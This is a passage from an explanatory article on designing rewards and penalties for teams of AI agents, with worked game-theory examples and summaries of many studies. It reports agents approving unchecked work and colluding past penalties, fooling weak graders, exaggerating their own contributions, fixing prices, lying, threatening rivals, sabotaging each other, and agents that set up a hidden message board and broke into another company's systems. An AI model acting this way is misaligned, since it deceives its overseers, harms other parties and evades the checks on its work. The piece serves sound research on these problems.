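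Combining the choices of different models lowered results, mainly for the models that cooperated most. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 88% with a copy of itself to 67% with other models, while Grok 4.1 Fast, which seldom cooperated, rose from 35% to 39%. An owner whose agent is disposed to cooperate therefore cannot be sure that other owners' agents will do the same.

Cobben and colleagues then added one of five mechanisms to the prompt, in four different wordings each, and tested six models.

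| Mechanism | What the prompt tells the model |
|---|---|
| Message | The other side says that it will take the cooperative action |
| Contract | The other side has signed a binding contract to take it |
| Mediator | An independent mediator recommends that the model take it |
| Penalties | Both sides have signed a contract, and the model faces a penalty if it doesn't take it |
| Payments | The other side will pay the model for taking it |

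Without a mechanism, these models reached the best outcome 62% of the time. All five mechanisms raised that rate on average, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for the contract to 31 for the mediator. The average gain also varied by model, from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

The contract's poor result makes sense, because it binds only the other side, whereas the contracts that Christoffersen and colleagues studied bind everyone who signs. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would most like to go straight while the other swerves. A model that learns that the other driver will swerve therefore does best by going straight. Both copies received this assurance, so crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with the contract and 26% with the message.

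The mediator's success is harder to interpret as evidence about incentives. A recommendation doesn't change anyone's payoff, yet it worked better than the promised penalties and payments. The prompts for the mediator, penalties and payments all specify which action to take, while the prompts without a mechanism don't, so some of the improvement may come from models following a suggestion. The penalty is only a sentence in the prompt, with no size given. Nobody collects it, and the scores use the original payoffs. The model also decides only once and can't find out whether the threat is real.

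A penalty that actually reduces an agent's reward gives stronger evidence than an invented one, because the agent can test it. In the experiments on formal contracts, agents trained for a million steps or more and lost reward whenever they broke the terms. A model that obeys an invented penalty might ignore it after seeing that nothing happens, or if the prompt described the situation differently. Adding numerical payoffs to the scenarios made models reach the best outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken less often, by 10.6 percentage points.

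### Enforcing the rules

Real payments require someone who can collect them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can enforce a VCG mechanism on powerful agents outside platforms built for the purpose. A server's operator is well placed to collect payments because it can refuse jobs from a company that doesn't pay.

Ghoroghi proposes preventing some harm directly, with an independent check between the agents in a building and the equipment they control. If an agent's command would make a tenant's room too cold, the check blocks it before it reaches the heating system, whatever the agent's incentives. The check relies on a simulation of the building, so it can be wrong. The building also needs a safe default for when the check blocks a command.

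A limit on a shared resource doesn't determine who gets to use it. If the server accepts the first 6 jobs and rejects the rest, each company will rush to submit its jobs early, including those worth little. Ghoroghi foresees the same race in buildings, where every permitted command uses up some of the heat or electrical capacity that later ones need. The server's operator therefore needs a rule for dividing the 6 places. If it wants them to go to the most valuable jobs, it again has to find out what each job is worth to its owner.

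## How each design is manipulated

The designer has to calculate every reward from some record of what the agents did and what it was worth. An agent can sometimes earn more by distorting that record than by doing better work, and the design determines who gains.

Suppose the three agents on the server submit 2 jobs each, and the designer relies on the agents to report what their jobs were worth. One agent could overstate the value of its jobs by 3 units, or claim credit for 3 units of value that a teammate produced.

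| What the agent does | Shared reward | Individual reward with a charge |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates its own results by 3 | All three agents gain 3 | It gains 3 and the others gain nothing |
| Claims 3 of a teammate's results | Nobody gains | It gains 3 and the teammate loses 3 |

The last column applies to both the flat charge of 4 and the difference reward. With a difference reward, an overstatement of 3 raises G and what G would have been without a given teammate by the same amount, so it cancels out of that teammate's reward.

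A shared reward removes the motive to take credit from teammates, but it gives all the agents a motive to inflate the joint score. An agent that exposed the overstatement would lower its own reward by 3. With individual rewards, a teammate loses nothing by exposing an overstatement, and it gains if its own results were taken. The agents in *Avalon-M1*, trained on a shared reward, became less likely to report problems to people, although the study can't show that the reward was the cause.

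Some members of a team may also work against the rest. *Colosseum* (2026) defines collusion in a team with a joint reward as coordination by a coalition on its own hidden objective that lowers the joint reward. The joint reward gives no motive for this, so the hidden objective must come from elsewhere, such as an agent's instructions.

### Agents that check one another's work

A designer can try to catch inflated results by having the agents review one another, but then the reviewers need a reward too. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which reviewers learn to approve work they haven't checked.

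Two agents play ten episodes. In each one, both complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after it has received the complete log of how its partner did the task. But the logs are thousands of characters long and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rules always require them to reject. The pair earns 10 points each time an agent accepts correct work or rejects incorrect work. Since about 87% of the work is correct, always accepting earns 8.7 points per verdict on average, while following the rules earns 1.3.

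The agents follow the rules at first. Each time they reject correct work, they learn that their verdict was wrong and write themselves notes that relax the log requirement. Pairs of Qwen3.6-27B agents ended up accepting each other's work without the log in 65% of episodes.

The obvious remedy is a penalty for the harm of accepting faulty work. Suppose a reviewer gains 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one, plus a further λ if it accepted work that was faulty. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting blindly still earns more than rejecting whenever

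λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty has to exceed about 11 when p = 0.87, and 36 when p = 0.95. As the agents get better at their tasks, a careless reviewer incurs the penalty less often, so the designer would have to keep raising it.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depends on evidence. A reviewer that has the log gains 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it gets 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the work is correct. Accepting without the log therefore always scores lower than rejecting, whatever the value of p. After this training, both agents accepted without the log in only 1% of test episodes, even though they still received the same feedback that their rejections were wrong. There was no detectable change in how many tasks they solved.

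When the channel was wide enough for the log, acceptances backed by it rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts, so the agents hadn't simply learned to reject everything. A trained agent also kept refusing when paired with an untrained partner that went on accepting. To train this way, the designer needs a mechanical check that the evidence arrived and must know whether the work was correct.

The same problem arises when a language model grades the team. According to Zhang, a grader from the same model family as the agents can drift with them until its scores carry no information. The only remedy in Zhang's collection is to use graders from different families, and Zhang calls this remedy brittle.

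### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Once agents have learned to approve each other's work, changing the reward may come too late. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a shorter version of the same game with three language models. Cahyono saved each pair's history once the pair was colluding, then resumed the game with one thing changed.

Adding a penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance did not significantly reduce collusion in any of the models. Only one model clearly colluded less after an audit message explained the violation. Most pairs kept colluding after a notice that rewards had stopped. Replacing one agent ended the collusion when there was no reward, but when the reward continued, collusion often resumed between the remaining agent and the newcomer.

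Two changes did work in all three models. Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every pair. Widening the channel enough to carry the complete logs also worked, and agents that had been colluding then rejected almost all the faulty work that Cahyono planted.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a case in which a penalty reduced collusion among simulated pricing programs that had learned to keep prices high. When researchers penalised a program for charging more than the market average, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Those programs updated their estimates after every reward, so a large enough penalty was bound to change their choices. Cahyono's language models, however, received no further training, and the penalty appeared only as a lower score in their records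 for four episodes. Cahyono's result therefore provides little evidence about penalties applied during training. It also covers only 15 pairs per model, all chosen because they had colluded.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest borrowing leniency programmes from competition law, where the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment. A shared reward removes agents' motive to expose one another, and leniency would restore it. But it can be hard to tell which agent started the collusion, and a developer could escape a penalty by redeploying a slightly altered model under a new name. Harsh penalties may also discourage useful cooperation.

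### Claiming credit and hiding work

Individual rewards give an agent a reason to make its own contribution look larger. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told language models that only one of them could win the debate and that the losers would be removed from the platform. The models began to exaggerate the quality of their own proposals and attack the others' proposals. Among four agents discussing open research questions, a score for such behavior rose from 0.25 to 1.15, while the factual accuracy of their answers dropped from 0.28 to 0.10.

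A neutral judge that commented on each proposal brought the behavior score back to 0.55 and raised accuracy to 0.21. On questions with a definite answer, the threat had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 24% to 20%. On these questions, the judge made the agents less aggressive but cut accuracy to 10%, possibly because it discouraged the guesses that a difficult search requires.

Without such pressure, models may not be especially self-serving. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs divided the credit for a harvest and the blame for being captured. Humans who had chosen a safer position than their partner took 47% of the credit but only 30% of the blame. Language models in that position took 43% of each, although those in the riskier position took somewhat less blame than credit.

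An agent can also exploit a reward for contributions without lying. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents needed information from one another to finish their tasks. The researchers added a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for every truthful message. OpenAI's o3 more than doubled its performance, and two other models improved by 50–80%. But some models also began sending information nobody had asked for, because the bonus covered those messages too.

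A difference reward is harder to exploit in this way, since a useless message doesn't change G. Its weak point is the baseline, as in the earlier example where one agent filled the server before another could use it. An agent can also influence the baseline by making itself hard to replace. Suppose an agent discovers a better way to do a task. If it shares the method, the team scores 10 with the agent and would score 8 without it, so the agent's reward is 2. If it keeps the method secret, those scores drop to 9 and 4, and its reward rises to 5.

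| What the agent does | G | G without the agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the method | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Keeps it secret | 9 | 4 | 5 |

With a shared reward, the agent would share the method. Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to reset everything the agent's action affects. This would also remove the motive for secrecy, but the designer would have to know that the agent's choice affects what its teammates know.

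### Credit under a weak grader

All these designs are easier to exploit when the grader can't tell good work from bad. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project at Stanford, Park trained teams of three language models to write programs. A smaller model read each team's discussion and code and gave a score between 0 and 1 without seeing the tests the code had to pass. Code that failed the tests still received 0.61 on average, compared with 0.73 for code that passed.

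Park compared three ways of turning this score into rewards and also trained an agent that worked alone. The table shows results on new problems, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Grader's score | Share of problems solved | Excess score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Separate grade for each agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Difference reward | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| One agent alone | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

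Teams got higher scores while solving fewer problems, whether their agents shared a reward or were graded separately. Park concludes that designers should credit each agent for its effect on the score.

The theory doesn't predict this advantage, because a difference reward based on the grader's score ranks an agent's actions exactly as the shared score does. A trick that fools the grader should therefore raise both rewards. The advantage probably comes from how the agents learn. Park multiplies the team's update by each agent's credit, so an agent whose messages barely change the score learns little about anything, including how to fool the grader. The study suggests that the choice of reward can affect how much a team exploits its grader, but with only one pair of models and 50 test problems, it is too small to justify recommending one design over another.

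### Colluding against a charge

A penalty for harm is designed for agents that ignore the harm they do to one another. If the agents coordinate, they already take that harm into account, so the penalty makes them count it twice.

Under the flat charge of 4, each agent on the server submits 2 jobs and keeps 4 after the charge, so the three keep 12 in total. Suppose they agree to maximise what they keep together, which is

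X(12 − X) − 4X = X(8 − X).

This is highest at X = 4. They cut their jobs from 6 to 4 and keep 16, while the total value falls from 36 to 32.

| Charge per job | How the agents choose | Total jobs | G | Charges | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Separately | 9 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 0 | Together | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 4 | Separately | 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | Together | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |

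Without a charge, coordination would have produced the best outcome. Before setting a charge, the designer therefore has to know whether the agents coordinate. If each job also causes outsiders a loss of 3, the charge per job should be 3 for agents that coordinate and 6 for agents that don't.

In a single round, an agent gains by breaking the agreement. With the 4 jobs split equally, each agent keeps 5.3. If the other two hold to the agreement, an agent can submit 2.67 jobs instead of 1.33 and keep 7.1, which is 1.8 more. But if the others respond by going back to 2 jobs each for good, the cheater then keeps only 4 per round, 1.3 less than under the agreement. With that response, the agreement holds if there is always at least a 4 in 7 chance of another round.

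Agents that receive difference rewards can collude to avoid the charge. If one of them submits all 6 jobs, it harms nobody and pays nothing, so the group keeps 36 instead of 12. The agents can take turns doing this, and G stays at 36. If they insisted on an equal split every round, they would cut back to 1.2 jobs each and G would fall to about 30. Clarke payments are also open to collusion. If B and C agreed to bid zero, company A would pay nothing for its exclusive hour instead of 7.

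Language models collude readily when they trade for profit. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that had the same costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. Such sellers would normally undercut one another until prices came close to cost. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

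Agreements between agents don't always hold. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which three models from different companies ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it.

Preventing communication may stop some price-fixing, but it can also prevent useful coordination. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents had no other way to coordinate and flooded the queue with automated requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing the queue, but competing sellers could use the same kind of forum to agree on prices.

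### Rewards for beating the others

Some designers reward an agent for doing better than the others. This is the opposite of a charge for harm, because the agent gains when the others lose. Suppose each agent on the server receives its own earnings minus the average earnings of the other two. If it submits x jobs and they submit t, its reward is

(x − t/2)(12 − t − x).

Its best choice is x = 6 − t/4, so in equilibrium each agent submits 4 jobs. The server carries 12 jobs, each worth nothing, and G is zero. No agent can raise its reward by changing only its own choice. If one cut back, every job would have value again, but each of the other two would gain more than it would.

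Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested how language models respond to such a reward. Two agents each prepared a software release on a shared system. Each was assigned only its own release but was technically able to interfere with the other's work. Some agents received their own score as a reward. Others received 50 plus half the difference between their own score and the other agent's, so they would gain 50 by cutting the other agent's score from 100 to 0.

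Agents interfered only when the prompt listed interference as an option. The table shows how often they interfered, out of 52 episodes, when it was listed.

| Reward | Does the prompt state what interfering would achieve? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative score | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative score | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

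On its own, the relative reward had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models interfered sharply more often when the prompt also spelled out the consequences. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, refused to interfere in any of the 100 episodes of a similar test.

In a second setting, Kanchi added checks that blocked any action on the other agent's work. These checks stopped the interference, but an agent could still get ahead by exaggerating how urgent its own task was. They didn't detect this because the agent was authorised to report on its own task.

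Competition between groups can have the same effect. In *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), 50 language-model agents reviewed one another's papers, and some belonged to rings of five that could favor their own members. In two versions of the simulation, ring members took 75% and 80% of their chances to sabotage a rival's paper, while reviewers outside the rings took 12% and 20%. A ring that wants to maximize its accepted papers has a reason to do this, so a shared reward within each group doesn't protect those outside it.

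Agents can come into conflict even when nobody rewards them for beating one another. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. Newer models were better at ending the conflict. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, although in some one agent had first won by force. In most runs, two older models either ended the conflict by force or never settled it.

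### Three kinds of training

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers how cooperative, credit-based and competitive training might affect groups of agents. The evidence is much better for some of its predictions than for others.

In cooperative training, agents learn to work as subagents under an orchestrator. Anderson expects this to make them quicker to abandon their own task for the group's. The main evidence is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately in a security test set up a hidden message board and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that subagent training played an important part in making the agents defer to one another, but this is a developer's interpretation of one incident, with no comparison group. OpenAI had also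 turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse. Anderson calls the conclusions somewhat speculative. Anderson also worries that agents trained to communicate briefly will write messages people can't follow, but this is conjecture.

Credit-based training rewards each agent for how much it contributed. Anderson predicts that agents will free-ride, claim credit falsely and disguise their work so that others can't take it. No incident supports this prediction yet. Ma and colleagues observed models exaggerating, which makes part of it plausible, but those models only read about a competition in their prompt and weren't trained on credit.

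The evidence is strongest for competitive training. In a simulated vending business, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the later Opus 5 fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds while achieving a record score.

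El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured a similar effect by training models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful. Anderson goes beyond these results in predicting that more competitive training will lead to more extreme behavior and make agents harder to correct.

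Anderson also argues that adding another grader to look for bad behavior won't solve the problem, because training will favor subtler versions of the behavior as long as it earns a high reward. The findings of Luo and colleagues are consistent with this. Changing what the reward counted worked in their experiments, while their analysis showed that a fixed penalty would become too small as the agents improved.

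### When competition helps

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that linking agents' rewards can also correct two agents whose biases the designer doesn't know, provided the biases are in opposite directions.

Both agents know the right value for an action, θ, and the designer wants each to choose it. Agent i has a bias b_i, so if left alone it chooses θ + b_i. If θ is 10 and the biases are 2 and −2, the agents choose 12 and 8, and their squared errors sum to 8.

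The designer now adds rewards that depend only on the gap between the two actions, a_1 and a_2. When the biases are always equal and opposite, the rewards in the proof reduce to the same penalty for both agents,

−½(1/η − 1)(a_2 − a_1)²,

where η is a small positive number that the designer chooses. Each agent can reduce the penalty by moving towards the other, and since their biases are opposite, they meet near θ. With η = 0.1, they choose 10.2 and 9.8, and the total squared error drops from 8 to 0.08. A smaller η brings them closer still. The designer doesn't need to know θ or the size of the biases to calculate the penalty.

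If the biases were 4 and −1, this penalty would bring the agents together near 11.5, because their average bias is 1.5. The general version of the rewards avoids this by working out both biases from the size of the gap and cancelling them. This works only if the designer knows exactly how one agent's bias determines the other's, and if a larger bias in one direction always goes with a larger bias in the opposite direction.

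If both agents have a bias of 2, they both choose 12, so there is no gap to penalize and neither has a reason to move. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee the best outcome when the biases can be any pair of numbers, and they leave open how to link rewards in that case. This limits the method's use for teams of copies of one model, which probably have similar biases. When Anthropic had 30 such agents build a game together, 18 independently chose the same name for a code branch.

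## Mixing the two designs and testing the result

A designer can set a reward between purely individual and fully shared by giving each agent its own payoff plus a weight w times the other agents' payoffs. A weight of 0 gives an individual reward with no penalty for harm, and a weight of 1 gives a shared reward. In between, the agent bears a fraction w of the harm it does to the others and receives the same fraction of the benefit.

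### Choosing the weight

If the other two agents on the server submit t jobs, an agent that submits x now receives

(x + wt)(12 − t − x).

The slope with respect to x is 12 − (1 + w)t − 2x, so the agent's best choice is 6 − (1 + w)t/2. When all three agents submit the same amount, t = 2x and

x = 12/(4 + 2w).

| Weight w | Jobs per agent | Total jobs | G | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
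| 0 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 0% |
| 1/4 | 2.67 | 8 | 32 | 56% |
| 1/2 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 34.56 | 84% |
| 3/4 | 2.18 | 6.55 | 35.70 | 97% |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 36 | 100% |

A weight of one half recovers 84% of the lost value because the loss grows with the square of the number of excess jobs. Any weight below 1 makes an equal split the only equilibrium. At 0.9, each agent submits about 2.07 jobs and G is 35.96, whereas at 1, any division of the 6 jobs among the agents is an equilibrium.

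A higher weight w makes the agents overshoot more when they all move at once, because each responds more strongly to the others' jobs. If each agent moves a fraction s of the way to its best choice in every round, the group settles only if s is below 2/(2 + w). When s is 0.7, agents with a weight of 0.5 settle at 2.4 jobs each. With a weight of 1, they eventually alternate between about 3.2 and 0.9 jobs each, and G averages about 25, less than the 27 they would produce with a weight of 0. The best weight therefore depends on how the agents learn.

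A mixture also combines the two designs' motives for cheating. With a weight of one half, an agent that overstates its results by 3 gains 3, and each teammate gains 1.5 by not challenging it. An agent that takes credit for 3 units of a teammate's work gains only 1.5, because it also bears half of the teammate's loss.

### Individual rewards that mislead a team

On the server, the agents' payoffs add up to G, so a weight of 1 leads to the right objective. In many tasks, G has no such division into individual payoffs. In football, goals are so rare that untrained players learn little from them, so designers add individual rewards for actions that usually help, such as passing and shooting.

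Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* how individual rewards can lead a team away from its goal. In one simulation, three agents had to reach a small landmark at the same moment. Each agent was rewarded for approaching the landmark and penalized for collisions, but the landmark was smaller than the agents, so they couldn't succeed without colliding. The individual rewards helped the agents at first but later hindered them.

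In simulated football, agents trained only on individual rewards initially scored more than agents trained only on goals. After about 15 million steps they began to score less, because they had found better ways to collect the individual rewards. Agents trained on the sum of both kinds of reward improved quickly at first but ended up scoring less than those trained on goals alone.

Wang and colleagues' method, Individual Reward Assisted Team Policy Learning, gives each agent two policies. One plays the game and learns from the individual rewards, while the other learns from the team reward using data from the same games. Early in training, the method pulls the team policy towards the individual one. Later it pulls the individual policy towards the team one, and only the team policy is used after training. In football, the method reached six goals per match within 5 million steps, while the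 others needed at least 20 million. Agents trained on goals alone caught up only near the end of the 50 million steps. The individual rewards sped up learning without changing its final goal. The developers of *Kimi K2.5* reduce their bonuses to zero during training for the same reason.

### Mixtures for language models

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, use a simpler mixture to train teams of language models. Agent i receives

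α · r_team + r_i,

where r_team scores the team's result and r_i scores the agent's own role. If these were G and the agent's own payoff on the server, α = 1 would count the agent's payoff twice and everyone else's once. That is the same as w = 1/2, and in general w = α/(1 + α).

In the programming task, one agent writes code and another writes tests for it. The team reward is the fraction of reference tests that the code passes. That fraction also makes up 80% of the coder's role reward, and the rest is for code that compiles and runs, so the coder's two rewards hardly conflict. The tester's role reward depends on whether a known correct solution passes its tests. A correct solution would also pass trivial tests, so an appendix defines another score for how well the tests catch planted bugs.

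At each turn, an agent writes four candidate outputs from the same starting point. The training program scores each one with the mixed reward, makes the better ones more likely and continues the task from the best. On three kinds of puzzle, teams built on an 8-billion-parameter model reached 96% to 99% accuracy when each role had its own policy, while a single agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 14% to 54%. This comparison shows that training a team helps, but not whether mixing the rewards does, and Zhao and colleagues set α to 1 without trying other values.

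In another experiment, they reduced the role rewards to a check that the output had the right format, and rewarded the team only for complete success. Accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on a box-pushing puzzle and from 93% to 89% on path planning, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku. The detailed role rewards therefore added at most 4 points. However, the experiment also changed the team reward, and it did not include programming or mathematics.

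*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the company DeepSeek, describes preliminary experiments in which a lead agent creates named teammates that stay available during a task. According to Zarov and colleagues, DeepSeek adds a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty to the team's outcome reward. Unlike a weight on other agents' payoffs, a collaboration bonus can reward teamwork that doesn't improve the result.

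*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) presents LEAD-RL, a method that trains a main agent and its subagents together and rewards the team only for the correctness of the final answer. It then uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging work, to correct how much of the credit each subagent inherits. Across five benchmarks and two model families, the trained systems gave better answers and struck a better balance between accuracy and computation, although the reward did not explicitly penalize computation.

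### Sharing rewards within teams

Agents can also pool only part of their rewards. Suppose each of the three agents on the server keeps half of its earnings and puts the other half into a pool that they divide equally. Each agent then receives two thirds of its own earnings and one sixth of each other agent's, so another agent's earnings have a weight of 1/4 relative to its own. To raise that weight to 1/2, the agents would have to pool three quarters of their earnings.

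The size of the group that shares rewards also matters. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) gave every member of a team the average of the members' rewards. Sharing helps agents learn tasks that bring them no direct reward, such as cleaning in Cleanup, the apple-picking game that Hua and colleagues also used. But as the team grows, each agent's actions affect the average less, until the agent can no longer learn from it.

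In a simple game where visiting one place makes a reward available at another, a single agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 67%. Performance declined once teams grew too large. In two more complex games, teams of two to four did best. In the apple-picking game, three members of a six-agent team specialised in cleaning, but two of them cleaned the same stretch of river.

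These experiments put every agent in the same team, so increasing the number of agents that shared a reward also increased the total number of agents. In the two complex games, the average reward could also have fallen because more agents were competing for the same resources. Zarov and colleagues trained nine agents successfully on a shared reward, so the best team size of two to four doesn't apply everywhere.

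*Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) lets the agents find the weights themselves. Six agents played the apple-picking game in three teams of two. Every 96 episodes, each agent could change the fractions of its reward that it kept, shared with its teammate and shared with everyone. An agent's share of a pool was proportional to the fraction of its reward it contributed, regardless of the amount.

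This rule lets an apple picker support a cleaner. Suppose the picker earns 10 and shares 20% of it, while the cleaner earns nothing and shares 100%. The cleaner receives five sixths of the pool of 2, or 1.67, and the picker ends up with 8.33. If both shared everything, each would get 5.

The agents began by sharing everything and eventually earned 34.2% more than a group that kept sharing everything. A group with fixed sharing inside each team earned slightly more than the learning agents but divided the reward less equally. Tilbury and Radke then trained new agents with the learned fractions fixed from the start. These agents earned the most, slightly more than the group with fixed team sharing, and divided the reward much more equally. A search for good weights may therefore mainly benefit the next group of agents, though the evidence comes from one game.

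### Testing a design

No formula gives the right weight or charge, so the designer has to test what the agents do under the chosen rewards. The table lists seven tests in the order to run them. "Published" means researchers have defined or used a test of this kind, and "theory" means the test follows from the game theory of these designs.

| Test | Sign of failure | What to change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
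| Let one agent deviate from the intended plan | Its reward rises while G falls | The weight or charge, which is too low | Published |
| Let groups deviate together | Their rewards rise while G falls | The charge they are avoiding | Theory |
| | Their rewards and G both rise | How the agents explore and coordinate | Theory |
| Raise and lower the charge or weight | G improves in one direction | The charge or weight, in that direction | Theory |
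| | The agents don't react | How the charge reaches the agents | Theory |
| Replace or remove an agent | G collapses with a new partner | The range of partners in training | Published |
| | G doesn't fall when an agent leaves | That agent's reward, or the size of the team | Published |
| Change the team size | G falls further below the best attainable | The charge, or the size of the group that shares a reward | Published |
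| Measure harm to outsiders separately from G | Harm grows while G holds steady or rises | What G counts | Published |
| Repeat the tests after further training | The agents fail a test they had passed | The part that the failed test points to, or a bonus that should have ended | Published |

To measure the deviation gain that Hao and colleagues define, the designer trains one agent further while holding the others fixed. With the three agents on the server at 2 jobs each, this gain is 4(1 − w)², where w is the weight. The gain is 4 when w is 0, 1 when w is one half, and 0 when w is 1.

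The test should start from the plan the designer wants. With a weight of one half, the agents settle at 2.4 jobs each, where the deviation gain is zero even though G is below its maximum. If the agent's reward and G both rise, the agent hadn't finished learning and its reward may be fine.

Under the flat charge of 4, the three agents can keep more by acting together to cut their jobs from 6 to 4, which lowers G. A weighted mixture is safer against this because the three rewards add up to (1 + 2w)G, so the agents can raise their combined reward only by raising G.

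That guarantee doesn't extend to smaller groups, but their cooperation still helps on the server. With a weight of one half, two agents that coordinate cut their combined jobs from 4.8 to 4, while the third agent stays at 2.4. Each of their rewards rises from 23.04 to 23.52, and G rises from 34.56 to 35.84.

The designer raises and lowers the charge, giving the agents time to adapt after each change before measuring G again. Near the best charge, the effect of a small change is hard to detect because the loss in G grows with the square of the charge's distance from its best value. Doubling the size of the change therefore makes the effect four times as large and cuts the number of runs needed to detect it by a factor of 16.

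If the agents don't react at all, the charge may exist only on paper, like the penalty that Cahyono's models mostly ignored.

**An agent leaves or a new one takes its place.** Zhao and colleagues trained two small models for path planning, one to write code and one to check the result and choose the moves. The pair solved 96% of the tasks after training together, but only 16% when each had trained alone. When the researchers swapped the trained models' roles, accuracy fell to 6%.

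Swapping agents between different roles mainly shows that they have specialised. To test whether a team depends on particular partners, the designer should replace an agent with one that learned the same role in a separate training run.

Removing an agent can reveal a problem with the reward even if that agent is no worse than the others. The table shows G at equilibrium after all the agents on the server have adapted.

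| Reward | 2 agents | 3 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 32 | 27 | 11.9 |
| Weight of one half | 35.3 | 34.6 | 33.0 |
| Flat charge of 4 | 35.6 | 36 | 34.4 |
| Shared or difference reward | 36 | 36 | 36 |

With a weight of one half, G rises when one of the three agents leaves, because all three had been submitting too many jobs. The designer should therefore raise the weight rather than look for a fault in one agent.

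**The team grows or shrinks.** The best flat charge for n identical agents on the server is 6 − 6/n, which is 3 for two agents, 4 for three and 5.4 for ten. A charge set for a small team will be too low for a larger one. With a shared reward, the equilibrium total stays right, but each agent's own effect becomes harder for it to detect as the team grows, so the designer may need difference rewards or smaller sharing groups.

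The comparison should include the best small team available. When Zhao and colleagues added agents to a team with a judge, its accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 18.2% to 47.7%, but their two-agent teams, built on the same model, had scored 50% and 57% on that contest.

**Harm to outsiders is measured separately.** When each job on the server also harms outsiders, agents with a weight of 1 still submit too many jobs, as shown earlier. They would pass the other tests, because those tests use only rewards and G.

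*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives examples of harm that a task score can miss. During training, agents exploited security flaws and deleted system files. The developers count a run as failed if the agent crashes its environment, and they use access controls to block other attacks. An agent that does damage without causing a crash or triggering an access control could still receive full reward, so the designer needs a separate record of such damage. In their oversight scenarios, Zarov and colleagues also measured whether agents reported problems to people, which the task rewards did not count.

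A single round of tests can mislead a designer because agents' behavior can change as training continues. In Zarov and colleagues' public goods game, contributions peaked partway through training and then fell sharply. The scoring of Wang and colleagues' football agents improved during the first 15 million steps, but their rewards later made it worse. A designer who tested them only during those early steps might have kept the rewards.
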